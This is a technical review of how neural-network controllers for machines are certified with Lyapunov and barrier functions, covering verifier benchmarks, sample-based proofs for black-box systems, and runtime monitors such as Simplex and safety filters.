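The absence of a counterexample doesn't confirm a proof either. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about two image classifiers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 of ACT's reported proofs counted as correct. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

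The competition's Lyapunov benchmark has 80 problems about one controller and certificate with six state variables. Each problem covers a random ring of states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Both alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the problems and refuted the other 12. NNV refuted nine and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any, so only two tools could confirm a valid certificate on this benchmark. Another benchmark has 12 problems about neural safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, and six of the certificates were false.

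Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose V(x) = g(x) − g(0), where g is a network whose output is close to 1. Common 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers of that size by up to about 0.00000006. If V is roughly x², its computed value can round to zero within about 0.0002 of the target. A proof for such a V that claims to exclude only points within 0.000001 of the target needs more precise arithmetic.

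The best protection against rounding error is to require V to decrease by a margin well above that error, rather than by any amount above zero. A second verifier that uses a different method also helps. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate program can check it.

### Training that never produces a certificate

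Sometimes the learner-verifier loop keeps finding counterexamples until the engineer gives up, even though a valid V may exist.

In *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined such failures on 150 pendulum cases and 90 path-following vehicle cases, varying the machine's parameters and the random seed. They compared their method with those of Chang and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues, and with a variant called unknown Lyapunov control. They ran most methods without and with a shaping term, which pushes V toward a shape that fits the search region. The table gives both success rates where available. It also gives the average area of the region of attraction in successful runs, taken from the runs with shaping where they used it.

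| Method | Leaves out a region | Pendulum: success | Pendulum: area | Path following: success | Path following: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown Lyapunov control | yes | 12%, 37% | 11.3 | 44%, 43% | 0.93 |
| Chang and colleagues | yes | 55%, 89% | 15.6 | failed | none |
| Dai and colleagues | no | 69% | 30.8 | 29% | 0.81 |
| Lu and colleagues, own controller | no | 90%, 99% | 31.3 | 56%, 97% | 1.35 |
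| Lu and colleagues, LQR with a smooth limit | path following only | 90%, 99% | 17.8 | 100%, 98% | 1.18 |

Lu and colleagues blame the low success rates of the first two methods on the region around the target that was excluded from the check, which had a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the vehicle. They describe three kinds of result. In the mildest, the minimum of V lies slightly off the target and the machine settles nearby. In the second, V violates the decrease condition around the target. The verifier accepts V if the area of violation fits inside the excluded region, but if training gets stuck before the area shrinks that far, the verifier rejects every candidate until the run ends. In the worst, V passes although it is not a control-Lyapunov function.

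These cases show convincingly that a gap can let bad certificates through, but they are weaker evidence that the gap causes failed runs. On path following, Lu and colleagues' method succeeded in 100 per cent of cases with a gap and an LQR controller, and in 56 per cent without a gap and with their more flexible controller. The method of Dai and colleagues has no gap in this comparison and still failed in 71 per cent of cases. Adding the shaping term raised the 56 per cent to 97 per cent, which suggests that poor local minima in training matter at least as much as the gap.

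The success rates are also not like for like. Lu and colleagues checked their own candidates on a dense grid, with about 16 million states for the pendulum and 2.6 million for the vehicle, which is not a proof. Their V has a further weakness. It adds a network term that is never negative to

k log(1 + (Σᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*))²), with k > 0,

where x* is the target. They say that this term makes V positive everywhere except at the target. But errors of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero, so the term vanishes there too, and V is positive only if the network term is. A full proof that V strictly decreases would expose any false zero, because V would be at a minimum there and could not fall. A grid could miss it.

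When a loop does not end, the location of the counterexamples can help explain why. If they cluster at the target, the controller may give the wrong holding command. If they cluster at the edge of the box, the box may extend beyond the region of attraction, and the engineer can check a sublevel set instead. If they keep appearing elsewhere, a shaping term or a more flexible V or controller may help. Enlarging the gap until the verifier accepts the certificate only weakens the claim.

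### Dynamics that differ from the machine

Even a correct proof guarantees nothing about the machine if it uses the wrong equations, and the time step alone can make the equations wrong. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the forward Euler method with steps of 0.05 seconds, which assumes that the state keeps its current rate of change throughout each step. Suppose an engineer models the car on the cambered road the same way and chooses the very strong controller u = −40.5x, with the usual limits. In the Euler model, each step near the middle multiplies x by −0.975, and V = x² falls at every state with 0 < |x| < 1. But if the real car holds each command for 0.05 seconds, the factor is −1.025, so the car never settles and weaves about 0.025 to either side of the middle.

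Learned dynamics need an explicit allowance for error. Lu and colleagues require V' < −b on the learned model, where

b ≥ M(Kδ + ε + K̂δ).

Here M bounds the length of ∇V, ε is the model's error at the samples, and δ is the spacing between samples. K and K̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the real and learned dynamics, and they limit how far the two can drift apart between samples. For the car with u = −2x and V = x², M is 2. If δ and ε are both 0.01 and both Lipschitz constants are 1.5, b must be at least 0.08. V' is −0.08 or lower only for |x| between 0.2 and about 0.96, so the model's error alone leaves a gap of radius 0.2 around the target. Lu and colleagues set b to 0.1 in their experiments and note that choosing it properly takes prior knowledge of the system.

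The competition's Lyapunov benchmark uses a learned model of a drone, so it would need such an allowance too. A written specification can also differ from the simulator used to test the controller, as it does for the highway car discussed below. In both cases, the engineer has to bound the difference and repeat the proof with that bound included.

### A checklist

1. Confirm that the decrease condition uses the network's own command and not just some allowed command.
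2. Give the controller the target state and check that the machine would stay there.
3. Find the radius or tolerance left out around the target and convert it into the machine's units. Look for a separate proof for the inside, or a stated distance within which the machine stays.
4. Find the level of V that defines the certified set. If the claim names only a box, compute the level from V at the edge, or just beyond it in discrete time.
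5. Make sure that a verifier covered the whole region. Grids, simulations and gradient searches do not.
6. Compare the margin in the decrease condition with the rounding error and the model's error.
7. Run a second verifier that uses a different method, and evaluate any counterexample on the network that will actually run.
8. Compare the equations, time step and command limits in the proof with those of the machine.

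## Certifying from samples when the network or the dynamics cannot be read

The proofs described so far depend on a verifier that has access to the controller and the equations of the machine. If a supplier keeps the weights secret, or nobody has reliable equations, an engineer can only put the system in a chosen state, run it and record what happens. Each query returns one command or one rate of change. In the earlier search with a demonstrator, queries only helped to propose a candidate, and a verifier then used the equations to prove that the candidate was valid. Here the proof must also be based on queries.

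### What queries alone can prove

No finite number of queries can confirm a certificate, though a single query that finds V rising can refute one. Suppose an engineer queries the controller of the car on the cambered road in a million states and finds that V = x² falls in all of them. A second controller could give the same commands everywhere except between two neighbouring queried states, where it steers the car outward and V rises. Both controllers answer all million queries identically, so any procedure that relies only on the answers and certifies the first controller must also certify the second. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because identical answers lead to the same next query.

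Knowing that the controller is continuous does not help either, since a continuous function can rise and fall again inside any gap. But it needs a steep slope to do so. Suppose the controller returns −1 at x = 0.60 and at x = 0.61. To stop the car at 0.605, it would have to return −0.605 there, a change of 0.395 over a distance of 0.005, which is a slope of 79. If someone can guarantee that the slope never exceeds 50, the two queries rule out a failure anywhere between them.

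Every guarantee from samples requires an assumption that connects the sampled states to the unsampled ones. This assumption may be a limit on slope, a list of the functions that make up the dynamics, or random sampling from the distribution the machine will encounter in use.

### A known Lipschitz constant

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, state the basic rule for systems that act in steps. Let D(x) be the change in V over one step from state x, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of D. If a sample s lies within a distance r of x, then

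D(x) ≤ D(s) + Lr.

Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the change in the control-Lyapunov function V, as a function of the state. If every state in the region has a sample within distance r, and V drops by more than Lr at every sample, then V drops throughout the region.

On an even grid with a sample at the centre of each cell, the worst-placed states are the corners, half a cell diagonal away. For cells of side h in n dimensions, this distance is h√n/2. If V drops by at least m at every sample, the proof therefore needs

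L · h√n/2 < m.

A box with sides of length 2 then needs about (L√n/m)ⁿ samples. The table gives this number for L = 10 and m = 0.05.

| State variables | Side of a cell | Samples | Time at a million queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0071 | 80,000 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0050 | 26 billion | 7 hours |
| 6 | 0.0041 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | about 440 years |

A simulator or a secret network may handle a million queries per second, but a real machine that handles one per second would need most of a day for the two-dimensional grid and about 800 years for the four-dimensional one.

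Halving the margin m multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ, just as doubling the constant does. The drop in V shrinks to zero at the target, so the grid always has to leave out a region around it.

Richards and colleagues also describe a version for systems whose next state is uncertain. It replaces D(s) with an upper confidence bound from a statistical model, such as a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and a likely range of error at every state. The certificate then holds with high probability if the model's assumptions about the system are right.

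### Sampling densely only where V falls slowly

An even grid uses the same spacing everywhere, although V may fall quickly in most of the region. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, avoid much of this waste by bounding V' directly. They choose V themselves, so they know its gradient at every state, and only the dynamics f of the closed loop are unknown. If f has Lipschitz constant L and a query at s has returned f(s), then

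V'(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(s) + ‖∇V(x)‖ · L · ‖x − s‖.

The right-hand side contains nothing unknown, so a solver can check whether it is negative throughout a region.

For the car on the cambered road, let V = x² and u = −2x, with the usual cut-offs. For positive x, the bound is negative wherever L|x − s| is smaller than the car's inward speed at s. The closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the car moves inward at 0.5 when s = 0.5, so this one sample is enough to prove that V falls at every state between 0 and 1. If L is overestimated tenfold, the same sample covers only the states between 0.45 and 0.55. Covering every state from 0.1 to 0.9 then takes 37 samples on an even grid, or 17 if they are closer together where the car moves slowly.

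In more dimensions the method works as follows:

1. Divide the region into triangles, or tetrahedra for three state variables, with a sample at every corner.
2. In each triangle, let dReal search for a state where none of the corners' bounds is negative. If there is no such state, V falls throughout the triangle.
3. If dReal returns a state, query the system there. If V doesn't fall there, the learner has to propose a new V. If it does, the state becomes a new corner, and smaller triangles replace the old ones.

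The learner proposes quadratic functions by the analytic-centre method that Chen and colleagues used. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, though it may end without a verdict if some triangle shrinks below a chosen size. They also prove that some finite density of samples is always enough to certify a valid V on a closed, bounded region that excludes the target.

The table gives some of their results. The radius in the last four rows is the outer limit of the region they tried to certify.

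| System | State variables | Lipschitz constant | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 4.6 | 488 | Proved in 2 seconds |
| Car with the Stanley steering rule | 2 | 3.3 | 829 | Proved in 8 seconds |
| Path following, neural controller | 2 | 62 | 9,825 | Proved in 25 seconds |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 12,752 | 78,182 | Neither proved nor refuted |
| Polynomial system, radius 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1,111 | Proved in 22 seconds |
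| The same, radius 5 | 2 | 3,577 | 92,708 | Proved in 10 minutes |
| The same, radius 10 | 2 | 57,063 | over 500,000 | Stopped at the sample limit |
| Another polynomial system, radius 10 | 3 | 24 | 37,675 | Proved in 47 minutes |

For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) had used 9 million samples to certify roughly the same region of attraction. The reduction in samples comes from their uneven spacing, with the largest triangle in the final proof about 25 times as wide as the smallest. Hardly any of the samples were used to find V. In the first four rows, the learner's first candidate, based on 16 or 36 samples, was already valid, and the remaining queries were used only to prove it.

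The method could not certify the pendulum's controller because the controller is too aggressive. It is a single neuron that applies a torque of 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.3θ'), where θ is the angle from upright. Near the target, the torque changes by about 466 newton-metres per radian. Dividing by the pendulum's small moment of inertia, 0.0375, gives a change in angular acceleration of more than 12,000 per radian. Certifying this would have required triangles less than a ten-thousandth of a unit across, so the program stopped without finding a proof. A separate check with the full equations confirmed that its V was valid.

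The Stanley rule is a steering formula designed for a driverless off-road car. The proof covers offsets of up to 2 metres and heading errors of up to 45 degrees, at a constant 2.8 metres per second. By the formula that Hsieh and colleagues derive for this car, increasing the speed to 20 metres per second would raise the Lipschitz constant from 3.3 to about 23.

### Where the constant comes from

Richards and colleagues rightly call Lipschitz continuity a weak assumption, since every network made of ReLU or tanh units has some Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. But a proof needs the constant's value, which is a much stronger requirement. Hsieh and colleagues computed the constants in their experiments from the equations of the test systems, and often computed smaller ones for separate parts of the region. Zhou and colleagues also had the equations. These experiments measure how many samples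 a proof takes once the constant is known, but they do not show that an engineer could certify a machine about which nothing is known.

Queries alone cannot establish the constant, because the grid that missed the spike near 0.605 also missed its slope. If an engineer trusts those samples and sets the constant to 1, the single query at 0.5 appears to prove convergence from every state between 0 and 1, even though the spike stops cars before they converge. Hsieh and colleagues suggest also estimating the constant from data, and they cite work that bounds the number of samples needed. Any such method must assume something about the system, or the argument about the two controllers would apply to it too.

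An engineer can choose a large constant to be safe, but overestimating it by a factor of k multiplies the number of samples in an even grid by kⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. A tenfold overestimate requires a hundred times as many samples with two state variables and ten thousand times as many with four.

For a secret network, the most promising source of a limit on its slope is the supplier, who has the weights. Programs such as LipSDP, which Zhou and colleagues ran on their own learned model, compute a proven upper limit. The supplier could disclose that number and let an independent laboratory confirm it, without revealing the network. For an unknown machine, an engineer would have to argue from physical limits, such as the smallest possible mass and the largest possible force.

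If only the network is unknown, applying the constant to the command alone and keeping the known dynamics exact can let a sample cover more states. For the car, the controller u = −2x has a slope of at most 2. An engineer who bounds the whole closed loop gets a constant of 1 + 2 = 3, and the sample at 0.5 then covers the states between 1/3 and 2/3. If the engineer keeps x' = x + u and bounds only u, the same sample covers every state between 0 and 2/3.

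A regulator with the power to demand a network's weights should probably do that before running billions of queries. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who has to certify a controller exactly as a vendor delivers it. They train a second, invertible network that distorts the state space so that a set the system never leaves becomes a box. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then proves that one step from anywhere in the box ends inside it. This worked on all of their test systems. But the verifier has to read both the vendor's network and a model of the machine, so the method helps only when the controller is a black box because it is hard to understand, not because it is secret.

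### A learned model with an error bound

Zhou and colleagues deal with unknown dynamics by training a network to imitate them. They then search for a controller and a V on the learned model, and dReal checks that V falls there at a rate of more than β. V then falls on the real machine too if β covers the model's error. The condition is the one that Lu and colleagues use:

β > M(Kδ + α + K̂δ).

The published values show where the error comes from:

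| | Path following | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K, Lipschitz constant of the machine | 45 | 33 |
| K̂, Lipschitz constant of the learned model | 108 | 634 |
| α, largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| δ, largest distance to a sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| M, limit on the length of ∇V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Required margin | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| β used | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In both cases the margin is barely large enough. For the pendulum, more than 80 per cent of the allowance comes from the learned model, which is 19 times as steep as the system it approximates. A smoother model would therefore help far more than more accurate predictions at the samples.

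The small values of δ also require many samples. The learned model takes both the state and the command as inputs, so for path following the samples have to fill a three-dimensional space. An even grid that leaves no combination of state and command more than 0.0001 from a sample would have about 13 trillion points. The finished controller gives only one command in each state, so sampling just those pairs would be enough, but that still requires close to a billion queries. The engineer has to repeat them whenever training changes the controller.

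The learned model also depends on the grid rule's assumption that K is a true upper limit for the real machine. Zhou and colleagues further assume that they know the linear approximation of the dynamics at the target, which they use for the small region that dReal leaves out. Their data contained no measurement noise. The model lets engineers use ordinary verification tools to design a controller for a machine whose equations are unknown. For a closed loop that already exists, the direct bound of Hsieh and colleagues needs far less data.

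### Dynamics built from known functions

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* needs only 50 to 300 samples because it assumes much more about the dynamics. It takes them to be a weighted sum of functions from a known list, with only the weights unknown. The list must contain every function that appears in the true dynamics, though it may also contain others.

For the car on the cambered road, the list might contain just x and u, so that x' = ax + bu. A query at x = 0.5 with u = 0 returns 0.5, which gives a = 1. A query at x = 0 with u = 1 returns 1, which gives b = 1. After these two queries, the engineer knows the dynamics in every state and can proceed with an ordinary proof using known equations.

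When measurements contain errors, many models fit the data, and the certificate has to hold for all of them. Suppose each of the two readings could be wrong by up to 0.01, so that a lies between 0.98 and 1.02 and b between 0.99 and 1.01. Under u = −2x with the cut-offs, V = x² still falls near the centre for every such pair. Toward the edge, where u = −1, it is certain to fall only while x is less than 0.99/1.02, or about 0.97, so the outer 3 per cent of the region can no longer be certified.

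When V and the controller are neural networks, the paper replaces this case-by-case reasoning with a single stricter condition. It adds two positive terms to V', one that grows with the noise limit and the slope of V, and one that grows when the data determine the weights less precisely. If the sum is still negative, V falls for every model that fits the data. With 50 noisy samples from a pendulum, dReal proved this condition outside a small ball around the target. Certification became harder as the number of samples rose, because the noise limit covers all the readings together and so grows with their number. The largest data set that still worked had 1,000 samples.

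Inside the small ball, the proof needs an upper limit on the closed loop's curvature. The paper uses the largest value found at a dense set of sample states, but the curvature could be higher between samples, which is the gap that the rest of the proof closes. The effect depends on the slack in the proof's condition. In an example with a magnetically levitated iron ball, the condition fails if the true curvature is more than about 1.5 times the sampled maximum. In another example, a chaotic system with three variables, it still holds if the true curvature is eight times the sampled maximum. Since the model and both networks are known at this stage, an interval calculation could replace the sampled maximum with a proven upper limit.

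It is often reasonable to assume that a short list of functions describes a machine, because mechanics determines which terms can occur. The assumption is much harder to defend for a neural network that cannot be read. A steering controller might contain a narrow spike that no short list of functions describes, and a model fitted from such a list would then miss the spike.

### Random samples

Random sampling needs no Lipschitz constant and no list of functions. The engineer fixes V, draws states independently from some distribution, such as a uniform one over the lane, and checks the conditions at each state. Let p be the probability that a sampled state violates a condition. The probability that N samples all satisfy the conditions is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were 0.001 or more, this would be at most 0.999ᴺ, which drops below one in a million at N = 13,809. So after 13,809 samples with no violations,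 the engineer can say with confidence 0.999999 that p is below 0.001.

This calculation does not depend on the number of state variables, so the same 13,809 samples are enough for two variables or twelve, while the grid rule already requires 26 billion for four. However, the conclusion from sampling allows some violations without locating them.

The calculation also requires the engineer to fix V before drawing the samples. If a learner adjusts V until it passes on a given set, V will pass on that set even if it fails elsewhere. The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples after training. If an engineer tests a thousand finished candidates on one set and keeps one that passes, the chance of accepting a bad one is up to a thousand times as large, and restoring the original confidence takes 20,713 samples.

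For some fits, statisticians have a smaller correction called the scenario approach. It applies when choosing V is a convex problem. This is true of a quadratic V because its conditions at each sample are linear in its weights. The engineer may then fit V to the same samples that support the guarantee, but needs somewhat more of them. A quadratic V in two variables has three weights and requires about 19,000 samples instead of 13,809. Neural network training is not convex, so the standard result does not cover it.

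### Why a small share of bad states can spoil many paths

Even a correct statement about 99.9 per cent of states may be of little use for predicting where the machine ends up. If the spike near x = 0.605 is made a hundred times narrower, V fails to fall on only about 0.003 per cent of the lane, and 13,809 random samples miss the spike about 64 per cent of the time. When they miss it, the statistical claim is still true, because the violations fill less than 0.1 per cent of the lane. But every car that starts between the spike and the edge of the lane on that side moves inward, reaches the spike and stops, so almost 20 per cent of all starting states never lead to the centre.

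With more state variables, many paths can go around such a defect. But a controller tends to steer paths from many different starts through the same few states, which a uniform sample may almost never include. Lyapunov's argument requires V to fall along the whole path, so a single state where V does not fall invalidates the argument for every path through it. Almost-barrier functions, which some driving studies discussed below use, have the same problem.

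A small chance of failure at each step can add up over a long trip. A controller that acts ten times per second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of landing in a bad state, 63 per cent of such trips would include at least one bad state. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be far lower or higher, and samples of single states don't show which. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* therefore limits its claim to one step.

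An engineer can bound the failure rate of whole trips by sampling trips directly, without V. If 13,809 independent trips, each run to its full length from a random start, all succeed, then with the same confidence fewer than 0.1 per cent of trips drawn this way would fail. The guarantee covers only trips of that length under the same conditions, so samples from a simulator with dry roads give no guarantee for rain.

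Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives a limit on a measured quantity instead of counting failures. Suppose an engineer records the car's largest distance from the lane centre on each of 999 independent trips. If the next trip comes from the same distribution, the chance that its largest distance exceeds all 999 is at most one in a thousand, because each of the 1,000 trips is equally likely to be the worst. That probability is an average over all the sets of 999 trips the engineer might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a limit that later trips exceed more often.

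Both techniques need a very large number of samples when failures have to be very rare. To show with confidence 0.999999 that fewer than one trip in a million fails, an engineer needs about 13.8 million trips without a failure, and has to start again after any change to the controller.

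## Guarding a black-box controller while it runs

If engineers cannot prove in advance that a network is safe, they can use a runtime monitor to check each command before the machine carries it out. When a command fails the check, the monitor substitutes a safe one. The safety proof then covers the monitor and its substitute command, so the network can remain a black box.

### A trusted controller in reserve

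Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. The fast program can still do the sorting if a small program, also proved correct, stops it from altering the items and checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program takes over, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

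A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. But one can check whether it leads to a state from which a trusted controller could recover. The Simplex architecture relies on this test. It combines an untrusted controller, a simple trusted fallback, and a rule that switches to the fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule for each system separately. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which pairs a complex flight controller with a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the second one can stabilise.

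Suppose the car on the cambered road moves in steps of 0.1 seconds and must stay within |x| ≤ 0.9. The fallback is u = −2x with the usual cut-offs, which keeps the car in this range if it starts there. If a faulty network commands +1 at x = 0.7, the next state is 0.87, so the monitor allows the command. At x = 0.75 the same command would lead to 0.925, so the fallback takes over. The monitor keeps the car in its lane, but the car may never settle in the middle.

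This approach still requires computing the recoverable region, which Yang, Islam and colleagues do with barrier functions in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The proof covers only the fallback, which may be a one-line formula, not the network's thousands of weights.

### When the fallback is a black box too

For many nonlinear machines, even the fallback is hard to prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid that proof by checking individual plans during operation. At every step:

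1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. A second untrusted controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere the machine can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the plan on a model of the machine. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If a check fails or takes too long, the machine continues with the previous plan, which has already passed its check. As long as the first plan is safe, the machine always has a safe plan to follow, and neither controller can cause a violation. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never interferes if the network's commands always leave a safe way out, the planner always finds it, and the check always accepts it.

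The method was tested on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew toward its centre. The backup plans came from neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, those networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, far more variables than in any of the certificate proofs described above, and the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

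A margin of half a foot was enough only because the simulated aircraft followed the model exactly. With wind or sensor errors, the monitor would have to compute every state that the plan could lead to. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics, but not for the aircraft.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to the fallback discards the network's command even if it was nearly right. A safety filter instead picks, from the commands that satisfy a CLF or barrier condition, the one closest to the network's. Ames and colleagues write this as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve at every control step.

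For the system x' = x + u with V = x², requiring V to fall at a rate of at least V gives the condition 2x(x + u) ≤ −x², which for positive x means u ≤ −1.5x. At x = 0.5, the command must be −0.75 or lower. The filter leaves a command of −0.9 unchanged. Under a command of −0.6, V would fall at a rate of only 0.1 instead of the required 0.25, so the filter replaces it with −0.75.

When the command enters the dynamics linearly, the condition has the form a + b·u ≤ 0, where a and b depend only on the state. Without limits on the command, the filter is then a formula:

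filtered command = u − max(0, a + b·u) b / ‖b‖²

In the example, a = 3x² and b = 2x. At x = 0.5 the network outputs u = −0.6, so a + bu = 0.15, and the formula subtracts 0.15 from u.

The filter uses the network's output but not its weights. If the filter acts continuously, a car that starts within |x| ≤ 2/3 converges to the middle whatever the network returns, and V at least halves every 0.7 seconds.

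*ShieldNN* (2020) describes a variant that replaces an unsafe command with the output of a second network rather than with the nearest safe command. The second network is built to be safe in every state. A controller that picks from a few fixed commands allows a simpler check, discussed below.

Filters can also wear out motors, because small fluctuations in the state near the edge of the safe set can turn a filter on and off rapidly (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Engineers can instead blend the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. But blended commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight toward it.

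### When no command satisfies the conditions

At x = 0.8, the condition in the example requires a command of −1.2, but the steering limit is −1. A command of −1 still lowers V, but more slowly than the condition requires, so the filter has no solution even though the car could recover. A car that starts within |x| ≤ 2/3 never reaches such a state. But *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) warns that, in general, the filter can have no permitted command partway through a trip, especially when the command limits are tight. Kim's test for a barrier function rules this out by requiring that every state in the claimed set have a permitted command.

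Ames and colleagues show how to build a barrier function with this property. They fix an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest safety margin along the path it produces. Kim's car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 10 when the car is 50 metres from the wall. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre satisfies the barrier condition whenever h is not negative, so the filter has at least one solution.

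A stability condition and a safety condition can also conflict. Suppose a parked van blocks the middle of the lane, so the car must stay at x ≥ 0.3. With h = x − 0.3 and α(h) = h, the barrier condition is u ≥ 0.3 − 2x. At x = 0.5, the command must be at least −0.7 to meet this condition and at most −0.75 to meet the CLF condition, so no command satisfies both. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) attributes such conflicts to designing the two functions independently.

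The usual remedy is to enforce the barrier condition strictly and let the filter violate the CLF condition at a penalty. If the penalty is high enough, the filter in the example returns −0.7. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies this to adaptive cruise control, where keeping a safe distance from the car ahead takes priority over the driver's chosen speed. But the proof of convergence no longer holds, and according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), the machine may not reach its target.

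A robot guarded by a control barrier function can get stuck even when there is a way around the obstacle. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) simulated a robot heading for (0, 0), with a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Starting from (4, 4), well to the side of the obstacle, the robot moved to the top of the obstacle and stayed there. The control-Lyapunov function was V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2, which increases in both directions along the obstacle's edge from that point. Reis and colleagues then let V rotate about the target as the robot moved, and in their simulations the robot reached the target from all the starting points they had used before.

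A barrier filter can also create unwanted resting points, even when the original controller would reach the target from everywhere. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that these points lie on the edge of the safe set, and that choosing another barrier function for the same set does not remove them. In one of its examples, a stable unwanted resting point exists whichever stabilising controller is used. The paper also shows that a filtered machine can circle forever or move ever farther away, so a filter that guarantees safety can still keep the machine from reaching its target.

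### Verifying a certificate only near the current path

Filters need a valid certificate, but verifying one over the whole state space may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a neural barrier function while the machine runs, checking only the states it could reach soon. In six dimensions, a grid with 100 points per axis has a trillion points, while a single known path needs only about 100. The saving is smaller in practice because the future path is uncertain, so the monitor has to cover a widening set of possible states.

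The monitor computes this cone from a model of the machine and the limits on its commands, without inspecting the controller. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point where the barrier function is zero. It then checks the barrier conditions in the ReLU network's linear region that contains that point, and in neighbouring regions that overlap the cone. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

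Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another one, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 seconds. They compared it with SEEV, a program that verifies the whole barrier function in advance:

| Barrier network | SEEV's result | Paths with a warning, looking 4 seconds ahead | Looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
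| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor ran on up to 323 paths per network and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. It found violations in the network whose validity SEEV could not determine. The invalid 16-layer network still passed every check on 142 paths, so a false certificate can hold at every state on a given path.

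A passed check guarantees that the barrier conditions hold along the path up to the chosen horizon, but only if the cone contains the true path, the local check is correct, and every check finishes before the next observation. An average check time of 16 milliseconds does not show that every check meets that deadline. A failed check provides only a warning, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may act too late if the machine is already near the edge of the certified set.

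### Repairing a network from the violations a monitor finds

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use a monitor to collect training data. They assume they can run the machine but do not know its equations. The monitor observes the state every 0.1 seconds and estimates the barrier function's rate of change from two successive observations. It flags states that violate a condition, and they then retrain the controller and barrier function on those states.

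The main test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Both networks were retrained after 1,000 monitored flights, and the results were measured on 50 more. One comparison used a simple monitor that flags only states that are already unsafe, and another used a monitor that also predicts violations.

| Version | States flagged | Share of time in safe states | Share of time the barrier function's rate condition holds |
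|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | none | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% | not measured |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, most states flagged | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

The certificate monitor flagged fewer states than the simple monitor but improved the controller more, probably because the barrier conditions often fail before the drone is in danger. For a simulated ship that was already almost always safe, Yu and colleagues kept the controller fixed and retrained only the barrier function, which then had far fewer violations.

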